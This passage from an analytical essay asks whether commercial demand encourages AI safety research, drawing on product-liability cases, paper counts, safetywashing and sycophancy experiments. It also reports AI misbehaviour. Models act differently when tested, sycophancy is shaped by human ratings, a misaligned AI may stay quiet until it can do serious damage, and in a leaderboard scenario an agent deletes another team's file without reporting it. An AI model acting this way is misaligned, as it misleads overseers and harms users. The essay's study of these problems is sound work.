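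This last result has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to more than 25 and found that southern California had a huge salmonella outbreak before the grades began, so illness was already falling from an unusual peak. Applying the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading produced the same "effect".

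In a reply with the same main title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the whole state, but agree that the difference from the rest of southern California is not statistically significant. They suggest that the Los Angeles grades may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. That is possible, but the end of an outbreak would produce the same pattern.

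Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The case is therefore good evidence that customers respond to hygiene scores they can see, but much weaker evidence that hygiene improved. A later study, *Digitizing Disclosure*, found that when the review site Yelp showed hygiene scores in San Francisco, people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning reduced those intentions by another 9% and made restaurants less likely to earn a second warning.

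None of this required research, because every restaurant already knew how to wash its utensils. Grades like these can get companies to use safety methods they already have, but these studies don't show whether grades would lead anyone to look for new ones.

### Software that works until someone attacks it

Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, applied Akerlof's argument about used cars to software in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). He argued that buyers can't tell a secure program from an insecure one. He added that people tend to want the program everyone else uses, so a company that releases its product early and fixes the security later can beat a more careful rival.

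Security certificates helped buyers less than crash ratings did, because software companies often chose and paid the laboratory that evaluated their products and so had a reason to pick a lenient one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which publishes crash ratings, is instead funded by insurers, who pay when people crash.

Some of the harm also falls on strangers. Anderson suggested that people who would happily spend $100 to protect their own computers from viruses might not spend even $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against someone else.

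Anderson argued from incentives and examples and did not measure how much security research the market had lost, so the argument is weaker evidence than the scanner study. But software is more like AI than scanners are, because testing can't easily show that either is safe. Suppose a program has 1,000 equally obscure flaws and its maker finds and fixes 900 of them. An attacker who has found one of the original flaws has a one in ten chance that it is among the 100 that remain. To the customer, the program works well whether or not that flaw was fixed.

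### When liability helps and when it drives suppliers away

In Anderson's best-known example, American banks had to refund a disputed cash machine withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to show that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security than American banks did.

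Liability can also change what companies invent. Many American states have limited the damages patients can win for pain and suffering, which reduces what doctors risk when a treatment goes wrong. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) compared states with and without these limits from 1985 to 2005. There were about 14% fewer patents on medical instruments where the limits applied. The likely reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make accidents less likely, so reducing their liability also shrinks the market for those devices.

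The effect was much larger in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery, than in dentistry, and patents on non-medical measuring instruments didn't change, which fits this explanation. But the study counts all medical instruments, so it doesn't show how many of the missing inventions would have made patients safer. It also found no significant effect on the most highly cited patents, which is consistent with the evidence from drugs and wind power that demand encourages ordinary improvements more than it encourages breakthroughs.

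Liability had the opposite effect on medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. The joints began to break apart inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each joint and earned a few thousand dollars in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the lawsuits lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

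DuPont and several other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019), Galasso and Luo compare patents on implants with patents on other medical devices before and after 1990. They leave out jaw and breast implants, which had safety problems of their own. Patenting on the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. Foreign companies could buy their materials elsewhere, and their implant patenting fell less. The suppliers' own research didn't suffer, because implants were a tiny part of their business. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from liability if they had no role in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered after four or five years.

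Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where the same thing could happen, because large suppliers sell a general-purpose input to many small firms that might go bankrupt if sued. For example, an AI provider might refuse to serve medical start-ups if they brought in little revenue and their patients could sue the provider. But DuPont's plastic was not defective and DuPont could do little to make the joints safer, whereas an AI provider can often make its model safer. Protecting AI providers as fully as Congress protected DuPont would therefore remove their incentive to improve safety, along with their incentive to refuse such customers.

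Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied how patients' lawsuits against device makers affected innovation at 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major set of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the same category. The decline did not spread to other categories and ended soon after the lawsuits did. Patenting did not slow down, and the devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

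Liability lawsuits can give companies a reason to add safety features that customers dislike. *Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2023) gives the example of child-resistant medicine containers. Many adults find them hard to open, so a drug company can't charge more for them, but they can protect the company in court. Liability could also give AI companies a reason to add safeguards that make their products slightly more annoying to use.

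Liability still depends on somebody finding out about the harm. The FDA normally publishes reports of injuries involving medical devices, but from 1999 to 2019 it kept reports on about 100 types of device in an undisclosed database. Galasso and Luo used this difference to show that whether reports are public substantially affects how likely companies are to be sued.

### Hazards that leave nothing to count

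In most of these cases, someone could count the injuries or measure the danger. The FDA could list the overexposed patients, police recorded who died in which car, and surgeons could see broken jaw joints. Some AI failures are similar. If an assistant deletes a company's files, the company knows what it lost and which product did it, and other customers can ask for protection against the same failure.

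The scanner case also gives some reason for hope about less visible failures. Even after the accident, nobody could look at a cancer and tell that an ordinary CT scan had caused it ten years earlier. But the overdoses made people think about radiation in general, and hospitals began to ask for lower doses even in scans that worked as intended. An obvious AI accident might likewise make customers care about failures they can't observe directly.

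This was possible because engineers could measure the dose. A manufacturer that cut radiation by half could prove it, and a hospital could compare two machines before buying either. There is no similar measurement for a model's hidden goals. A carmaker can also neglect the untested side of a car, but the car can't detect a crash test and behave differently during it, as some AI models can when they are tested. Customers who became worried about hidden goals might pay for whatever looked reassuring, which would give developers a reason to supply it.

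Safety patents on scanners took about three years to increase clearly after the accident. The industry had that time because the accident harmed a limited number of people and left hospitals free to buy better machines. A misaligned AI system might behave well until it could do serious damage. Then no smaller accident would come first to create demand for safety research, and demand that appeared afterwards could come too late.

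## What AI companies and universities publish on safety

AI companies rarely disclose how many of their researchers work on each problem, so outsiders often count published papers instead. Universities make a natural comparison because they don't sell AI products. If commercial demand pulled research away from safety, companies would probably devote a smaller share of their papers to it than universities do.

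In the most direct comparison, companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than universities did. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). Strauss and colleagues classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, which made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

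### How far the comparison can be trusted

Strauss and colleagues looked for safety papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "security" and "evaluation", and removed the papers without a match, about half of the collection. They then used an OpenAI language model to screen the remaining titles and abstracts, which excluded most of those papers, and to sort the rest into eight categories. Each paper got only one category, even if it covered two topics, so the category totals are rough.

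Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit among the institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. Dividing credit this way hardly affects the main result. Without it, the shares would be about 15% and 12%.

How the papers were gathered could matter more. The study took Anthropic's and OpenAI's work partly from the companies' websites, including research posts that never became papers, and counted all of it as generative AI research. University papers came from an academic database and had to mention a term such as "language model". Anthropic publishes a lot of safety research, so it may account for much of the companies' lead. But even if all 62 of its papers were about safety, about 13% of the other four companies' papers would be too. Without OpenAI as well, that share could fall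 to 9%, but only if all of OpenAI's papers were about safety.

Universities also employ chemists, linguists and doctors who use language models without building them, and their papers lower the share of a university's papers that are about safety. The result is therefore evidence against the simplest claim, that companies neglect safety as a whole, but it doesn't show that commercial demand leads companies to do more safety work.

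### Safety topics that companies favour

The companies' safety papers concentrate on alignment and on testing models. Universities give far more attention to ethics and bias, such as whether a model treats people differently according to race or income. Strauss and colleagues define alignment to include making a model functional and helpful, so some of the companies' alignment research is also ordinary product development.

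Strauss and colleagues argue that companies neglect what happens after they release a product. They searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for eight topics that matter once a product is in use, and found them in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The counts below account for shared authorship and show where the difference comes from. The percentages are shares of each group's generative AI papers.

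| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Effects on behaviour, including sycophancy and persuasion | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Disclosure, copyright and commercial uses | 14 (0.9%) | 34 (1.0%) |

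Medicine, misinformation and finance account for the whole gap. Companies published proportionally twice as much as universities on accuracy, which paying customers notice, and only a third as much on misinformation, which mostly harms people outside the sale. That is the pattern we would expect if demand steered research. But the numbers are small, and the medical gap has a simpler explanation, since several of these universities run hospitals. (The text of the study gives 57 medical papers from universities where its table gives 53, which makes almost no difference to the 6%.)

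These figures also include papers that aren't about safety. A paper about using a language model to summarise financial news would count under finance. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones were about safety.

Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect partly on commerce, because a company that documents harm from its own product risks lawsuits and bad publicity. They also blame a concern with existential risk, meaning catastrophes that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. They think this concern leads researchers to study the model itself instead of the products people build with it. If they are right, companies publish so much on alignment partly because of what their researchers believe, regardless of what customers want. Strauss and colleagues don't try to separate the two causes.

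Universities also publish little on these topics, partly for reasons unrelated to sales. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71% of them academics, and interviews with 17. The main obstacles to research on real people were a lack of time, money and access to participants. Technical researchers also tended to value such research less. Another obstacle for academics who want to study AI products in use is that the companies hold the records of what users do.

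### Commercial reasons to study each topic

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked at why companies might choose one safety topic over another. They found 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 on technical ways to prevent large-scale accidents or misuse. They then considered whether research on each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful.

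The largest group, with 31 papers, was about better ways to train models using human feedback. This research has the clearest commercial benefit, because it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend. Nineteen papers were about mechanistic interpretability, which studies the numbers inside a model to try to work out how it reasons. Ten were about robustness, and nine were about tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies.

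Only one paper was about *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned to study the problem. Delaney and colleagues see several commercial reasons to avoid this work. It could alarm the public, encourage new regulation, or make a company look negligent in court by showing that the company knew how its products might be unsafe. Fear of liability could therefore discourage companies from looking for dangers, although it led medical device makers to improve their products.

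Delaney and colleagues found no papers on *control*, which aims to prevent a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. They also found none on the safety of AI systems that interact with each other, partly because of how they searched. Google DeepMind had published *Melting Pot*, a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents, but the title of its second version contained none of the search terms.

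Commercial value doesn't explain the whole list. Interpretability came second, even though customers barely notice progress in it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the company's history and values instead of any general commercial incentive. They also think that more honest models would be extremely valuable to companies, but they found only three papers on honesty. Some of the methods may be too theoretical to attract a company, or companies may be doing the research without publishing it. Delaney and colleagues also relied on judgement to assess incentives, because they had no figures for what customers would pay.

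### Research that companies keep private

Companies have several reasons not to publish safety research. Delaney and colleagues point out that rivals could copy a method that makes models both safer and more capable, and that attackers could learn how to get around a defence. A company may also not want to spend time writing a paper.

These reasons apply to some topics more than others, which distorts counts of published papers. Customers are most likely to pay for safety research that also improves the product, which is the research a company has most reason to hide from its rivals. Suppose a company has 20 people making its assistant more honest and five studying interpretability. If it publishes only the interpretability results, it will appear from a count of its papers to ignore honesty. Published papers may therefore understate how much demand encourages safety research, and may also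 fail to show what research companies have stopped doing.

Secrecy may be increasing. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published much less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023. They suggest the company might be holding papers back for competitive reasons, and that the decline also reflects its move from pure research towards products. But Microsoft and three of the six universities also published noticeably less, so commercial secrecy is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

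Companies are selective about test results too. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) compares what developers reported about seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all the developers reported scores on standard tests of capabilities such as coding and mathematics. On nine tests of properties such as security, fairness and truthfulness, most scores were missing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had scores on more than two.

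Stanford HAI notes that developers run their own safety tests and that some properties, such as fairness, are hard to reduce to one score for every use. But customers can't compare two models on a test that only one developer has reported, so a model's safety can remain hidden from them even after someone has measured it.

### The growth of safety research since 2019

Safety research has grown quickly at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. In August 2026, a language model classified all 55,794 papers that the conferences had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019, 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. The annual number of safety papers rose from 9 to 999.

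The largest proportional jump came between 2023 and 2024, when the share rose from 1.5% to 4.2%. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and sales of AI products were growing fast. Commercial demand could have increased the number of papers, but so could other changes in the same period. Researchers had capable language models to study, the public became more worried about AI, and governments and charities put more money into safety. These explanations are hard to separate because there is no unaffected group of researchers to compare with, as there was in the studies of vaccines and medical scanners.

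The classification identifies some of the organisations behind the 2,328 safety papers. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of them, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. There are no matching figures for these companies' other papers, so the data can't show whether companies favour safety more than universities do.

More than four fifths of the increase in safety papers between 2019 and 2026 came from outside the established safety field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation, leading AI company or major funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with an available full text did. Many of the other researchers have no AI product to sell, but they might still respond to demand indirectly, for example by choosing a topic that could get them a job at an AI company.

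Commercial demand alone doesn't explain the mix of topics either. Interpretability was the largest subfield over the whole period, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457 and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberately misleading inputs) with 298. Delaney and colleagues point out that academics may like interpretability because it produces publishable results and doesn't require the largest models.

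Some of the topics that companies neglected were also rare at the conferences, which had only nine papers on control and five on model organisms. Interactions between AI systems were more common, with 45 papers. These figures understate the total because a lot of safety research appears only in preprints, reports or blog posts. Even so, they give little reason to assume that universities automatically study whatever companies neglect.

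### Why the counts differ so much

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project that tracks scientific research, uses a much broader definition of safety. In 2024, its report *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that researchers published about 30,000 safety papers from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. An update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, estimated about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Annual output roughly quadrupled over those years, but safety still made up about 2% of AI research because the rest of the field grew too.

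ETO counts as safety research any work focused on making AI systems do their job with few harmful side effects in real conditions. This includes research on bias, explanations of AI decisions and how people interact with AI, but excludes most privacy research. A car company's study of how well a camera recognises pedestrians in fog could count, even if its researchers didn't consider it alignment work.

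Companies look much less important by this definition. In ETO's latest figures, for 2019 to 2024, 11,829 papers had an American author. That was 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 papers worldwide. The ten most active companies contributed to between 76 and 363 papers each, together only about 3% of the total. The true share is higher because some records don't show where the authors worked.

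The figures for China differ even more. ETO counts 6,772 papers with a Chinese author over the same six years, or about 94 a month. Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China, counts only technical research on the safety of the most advanced systems. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 papers a month over the previous half year.

Concordia's count rose from about 36 papers in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Single months can be misleading, but the increase since 2024 is large. Of the 28 key research groups Concordia identified, 20 were at universities, so companies don't seem to lead this research in China.

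| Count | Papers covered | What counts as safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from five companies and six US universities, 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability before and after release, including bias, privacy and policy | 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers |
| ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | All accepted papers, 2019 to 2026 | Misalignment and risks from advanced AI, but not general reliability or fairness | 0.3% in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026 |
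| ETO | AI research worldwide with English titles and abstracts, 2018 to 2023 | Anything focused on making AI work as intended with few side effects | About 45,000 papers, or 2% |
| Delaney and colleagues | Papers from three companies, 2022 to July 2024 | Technical work against large-scale accidents and misuse | 80 papers |
| *The State of AI Safety in China* | Chinese papers, in the six months to spring 2024 | Technical work on the safety of the most advanced AI | Nearly 15 papers a month |

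These definitions suit different questions. ETO's count includes so much ordinary engineering that it is a poor measure of research on hidden misalignment. The conference count is a better measure of that research, but it omits much of the robustness and reliability research that businesses might pay for. The 2% from one and the 8.3% from the other therefore don't show a fourfold increase.

### Companies' influence on other researchers

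Comparing companies with universities works best if the two groups choose their topics independently, but there are signs that they don't. The companies that Strauss and colleagues studied published fewer than half as many generative AI papers as the universities, but received about 120,000 citations to the universities' 79,000. Google DeepMind received more citations than the four most cited universities combined. The companies' lead is probably larger, because the data lack the main record of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations.

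Companies also lead in safety research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more safety citations than any of the six universities. Academics rely on companies for models to study, because industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

If commercial demand steers companies, and universities follow them, both will move in the same direction and comparing them will hide the effect. Citations can't show how often this happens, since a researcher may cite a company's paper only because an experiment used that company's model, and ideas also move from universities to companies. Strauss and colleagues note that many basic concepts come from universities before companies develop them further.

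### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

Even a perfect count of safety papers would include some research that does little specifically for safety. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes of many kinds, so its score on a safety test may rise even if nobody has worked on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how common this is. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability improvements as progress on safety.

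Researchers checked whether more capable chat models also do better on safety tests. They took the scores of 26 models on a range of capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, and put them on a common scale. As an overall capability score, they used the weighted combination of these scores that varied most from model to model, which captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' capability scores with their results on each safety test.

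Their measure, Spearman's correlation, compares two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n models, and d as the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety, two of them differ by one place, and the correlation between the rankings is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The average correlation between pairs of capability tests was about 0.68, so a safety test with a correlation of 0.8 would rank models much as another capability test does.

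About half of the safety tests were closely tied to capability:

| What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (two tests) | 0.62 and 0.79 |
| Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards (three tests) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |

More capable models knew more about ethics but were also more sycophantic. A company that pursued only capability could expect better scores in the first three rows but might do worse in the last two. The pattern could change as developers adopt new training methods, and Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking it regularly.

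A better measure can sometimes separate safety from capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure, combines calibration error with a term that falls as accuracy rises (lower scores are better). Suppose one model is right 70% of the time and always says 70%, while another is right 95% of the time and always says 85%. The first is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The second is too cautious but scores 0.1² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0575, which looks much better. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

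A high correlation between capability and safety scores doesn't prove that safety research on a topic is useless. Companies with the money to build capable models may also spend more on safety training, so both scores could rise together even if capability didn't improve safety. A researcher can also compare two training methods on the same model, which keeps most of its general ability constant. Ren and colleagues accept that this can help but say that researchers often drop such precautions once a test becomes popular. They add that companies looking for good publicity and academics applying for grants both have reasons to describe capability research as safety research.

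This matters most for training with human feedback, the topic that companies publish on most. It accounted for 39% of the papers that Delaney and colleagues found and includes *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check. The two tests that Ren and colleagues examined in this area correlated with capability at 0.78 and 0.89. Some of this research may still prove essential for supervising more advanced systems. But companies would have a commercial reason to do much of it even if they had no interest in safety, so it is weak evidence that they will also pay for research that customers can't see.

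## What AI users and business customers reward

Users' preferences affect AI companies' sales, and they also directly shape training, because developers train models to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. If people rate an agreeable answer above an accurate one, a model can become more sycophantic even if no manager decides that flattery is good for business.

### How ratings become training

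The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works like this:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict these choices. It can then give any answer a score.
3. The assistant answers many questions, and the training process adjusts it to produce answers with higher scores.

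Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, investigated which qualities people's choices reward. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from one of Anthropic's training datasets and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which came closer to the user's own beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature mattered:

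P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …))

Here f₁ is 1 if answer A has more of the first feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and a₁ is the weight people give to that feature. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but people also favoured truthful answers.

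Even a slight preference can matter a lot in training. Suppose that agreeing with the user has a weight of 0.24 and being truthful has a weight of 0.20. If the user is wrong, an answer that agrees scores 0.04 higher than a truthful one, so people choose it only 51% of the time. Training that maximized only this score would still teach the assistant to agree nearly every time.

Real training is less extreme, because it includes many kinds of questions and rewards many features at once. As Sharma and colleagues selected more strongly for answers that the preference model behind Claude 2 scored highly, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. But the selected answers were less truthful than those they selected after telling the preference model that the user wanted the truth.

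Later work suggests that the pressure to agree is uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) covers three datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest differences often came where the user deserved agreement, so people who reward agreement are often rewarding a correct answer.

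### Experiments on flattery

These datasets record choices between single answers, while a customer chooses a product to keep using. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to the customer's choice in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel that someone had described on Reddit, where other users had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that took their side or one that didn't. In the third experiment, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel of their own for eight rounds.

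People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers 9% higher for quality than people who talked to the critical one. They also trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. But they were 25% more convinced that they had been right in the quarrel, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects on judgement were larger in the imagined quarrels. Part of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who never used the chatbot.

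However, one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). People may prefer praise to condemnation and still be happy with a balanced assistant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include a neutral chatbot, and explain that people often took neutral answers as agreement.

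In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to have short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and one that challenged their views, all without labels. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% of participants picked the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those participants tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while people who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Since 45% chose one of the less flattering chatbots, companies may be able to sell both kinds.

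People also didn't seem to tire of flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people either to talk to one of the chatbots every other day for three weeks or to use none. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, and this feeling grew faster than among users of the neutral one. By the end they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). But because the researchers assigned the chatbots, the study doesn't show how long people would have kept using or paying for them.

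Other experiments suggest that demand for flattery levels off. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed their opinions with an ordinary chatbot, an "objective" chatbot or one of two sycophantic chatbots. Those who used the objective chatbot were less satisfied than those who used the ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41) and trusted it less. But ratings of the sycophantic chatbots didn't differ significantly from ratings of the ordinary one, and conversations were about the same length in every group.

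The strongest evidence of a limit comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, some with a more sycophantic version, and some used no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. For the sycophantic version, the gap was 59 points.

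Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic version of the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, although that result is only weakly significant. Conlon and Schwardmann attached a real incentive to the question about using it again, so the answers are better evidence of demand than ratings are. They also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. The ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. They suggest that current models may already flatter people about as much as people like.

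If so, the market isn't pushing companies towards ever more flattery, but a company that cuts flattery too far may lose business. The amount of flattery people like can still do harm. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

The two teams reach different conclusions about how sycophantic advice affects judgement. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed beforehand, 82% had expected it to push people further apart. But Conlon and Schwardmann compared the chatbot with no advice, while Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering adviser with a critical one. The topic probably matters too. A chatbot can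 supply useful facts about investing even if it favours the user's first idea, but in a private quarrel it has only one side's account.

People recognise sycophancy more readily when they are looking for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants asked to rate chatbots for sycophancy easily told the very sycophantic ones from the others, with a gap of 2.3 standard deviations. But the people Cheng and colleagues asked for general impressions called the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Cheng and colleagues speculate that people may like flattering models less once someone points out the flattery, as they would with an insincere friend. If so, a public sycophancy score could change which models people choose, but their experiments didn't test this.

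### What customers pay for

Most of these results are *stated preferences*, meaning what people say they like or would choose. *Revealed preferences* are what people choose when they have to give something up for it. The difference matters here because people can tell a researcher they would use a chatbot again without giving anything up.

Purchase records are the obvious evidence of what customers prefer. *State of AI* (2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models. Across these models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Claude Sonnet 4, at about $1.94 per million tokens, was among the most used, while a small Qwen model at $0.05 got little use.

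Better models usually cost more, so comparing the use of models at different prices mixes the effect of price with the effect of quality. Suppose a 10% price cut would by itself increase a model's use by 8%, but models that are 10% cheaper also tend to be worse, which reduces their use by about 7%. The data would then show an increase of only about 1%, even though customers cared a good deal about price. Such a small increase would not show that customers care far more about quality than price, or that they would pay extra for a safer model.

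*Demand for LLMs* (2025), which also uses OpenRouter data, points out that measuring the effect of price would require seeing the same model's price change. It finds that customers adopt new models quickly but don't all move to the most capable model at a given price. For example, customers seemed to treat Anthropic's Sonnet models as substitutes for each other but not for other companies' models. Customers evidently want different things, so a company can charge a markup without having the most capable model. A developer known for reliable agents might therefore find its own customers.

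Neither study isolates how much customers pay for an alignment property. *State of AI* describes the expensive models as "trusted", but its data can't separate the effect of trust on customers' choices from the effects of coding ability, speed or habit.

A choice experiment could separate them. Researchers would show buyers pairs of hypothetical agents that differed in price, accuracy, privacy and how often they cheat, and ask which they would buy. If buyers were equally likely to choose an agent that cheats in 5% of tasks and costs $100 a month as an otherwise identical one that cheats in 1% and costs $120, they would be valuing each percentage-point reduction in cheating at $5 a month. This would still measure stated preferences, and people often say they would pay more than they actually do. A stronger test would offer real customers the same model with and without an extra safeguard,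 at randomly varied prices.

Surveys of business buyers are less direct evidence of what businesses will buy. The surveys Plumb reported suggest that businesses are wary of AI agents. But a wary business can pay for a better-aligned model, add human checks or use agents less, and only the first rewards the developer for alignment. Surveys by companies that sell AI safety or monitoring tools deserve even less weight, because the vendor chooses the questions and often the respondents, and it gains if buyers look worried.

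### A public measure of cheating

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of how models behave on its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, which buyers usually can't compare for themselves. It runs each model through 25 scenarios and records how often the agent cheats. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

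Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models on this test. These are some of the results, including several that Faisal reports:

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
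| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise, with a range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, of 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences between models may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for that. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

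A public score is most useful to buyers who miss many of their own agents' failures. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks a month and each cheat costs it $20. If the test rates carried over to this work, switching from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5 would prevent 100 cheats and save $2,000 a month. A company that noticed only a quarter of the cheats would estimate the saving at $500 and might not think switching worthwhile. It could use the published rates to correct that estimate, but they may not carry over, since the company's tasks may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's.

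A buyer would also need more than one score. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting prompt injection but cheated more often than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A hospital whose agent reads messages from strangers might care more about prompt injection, while a software company might care more about cheating. Developers may also concentrate on whatever the published tests cover, as carmakers may with crash tests.

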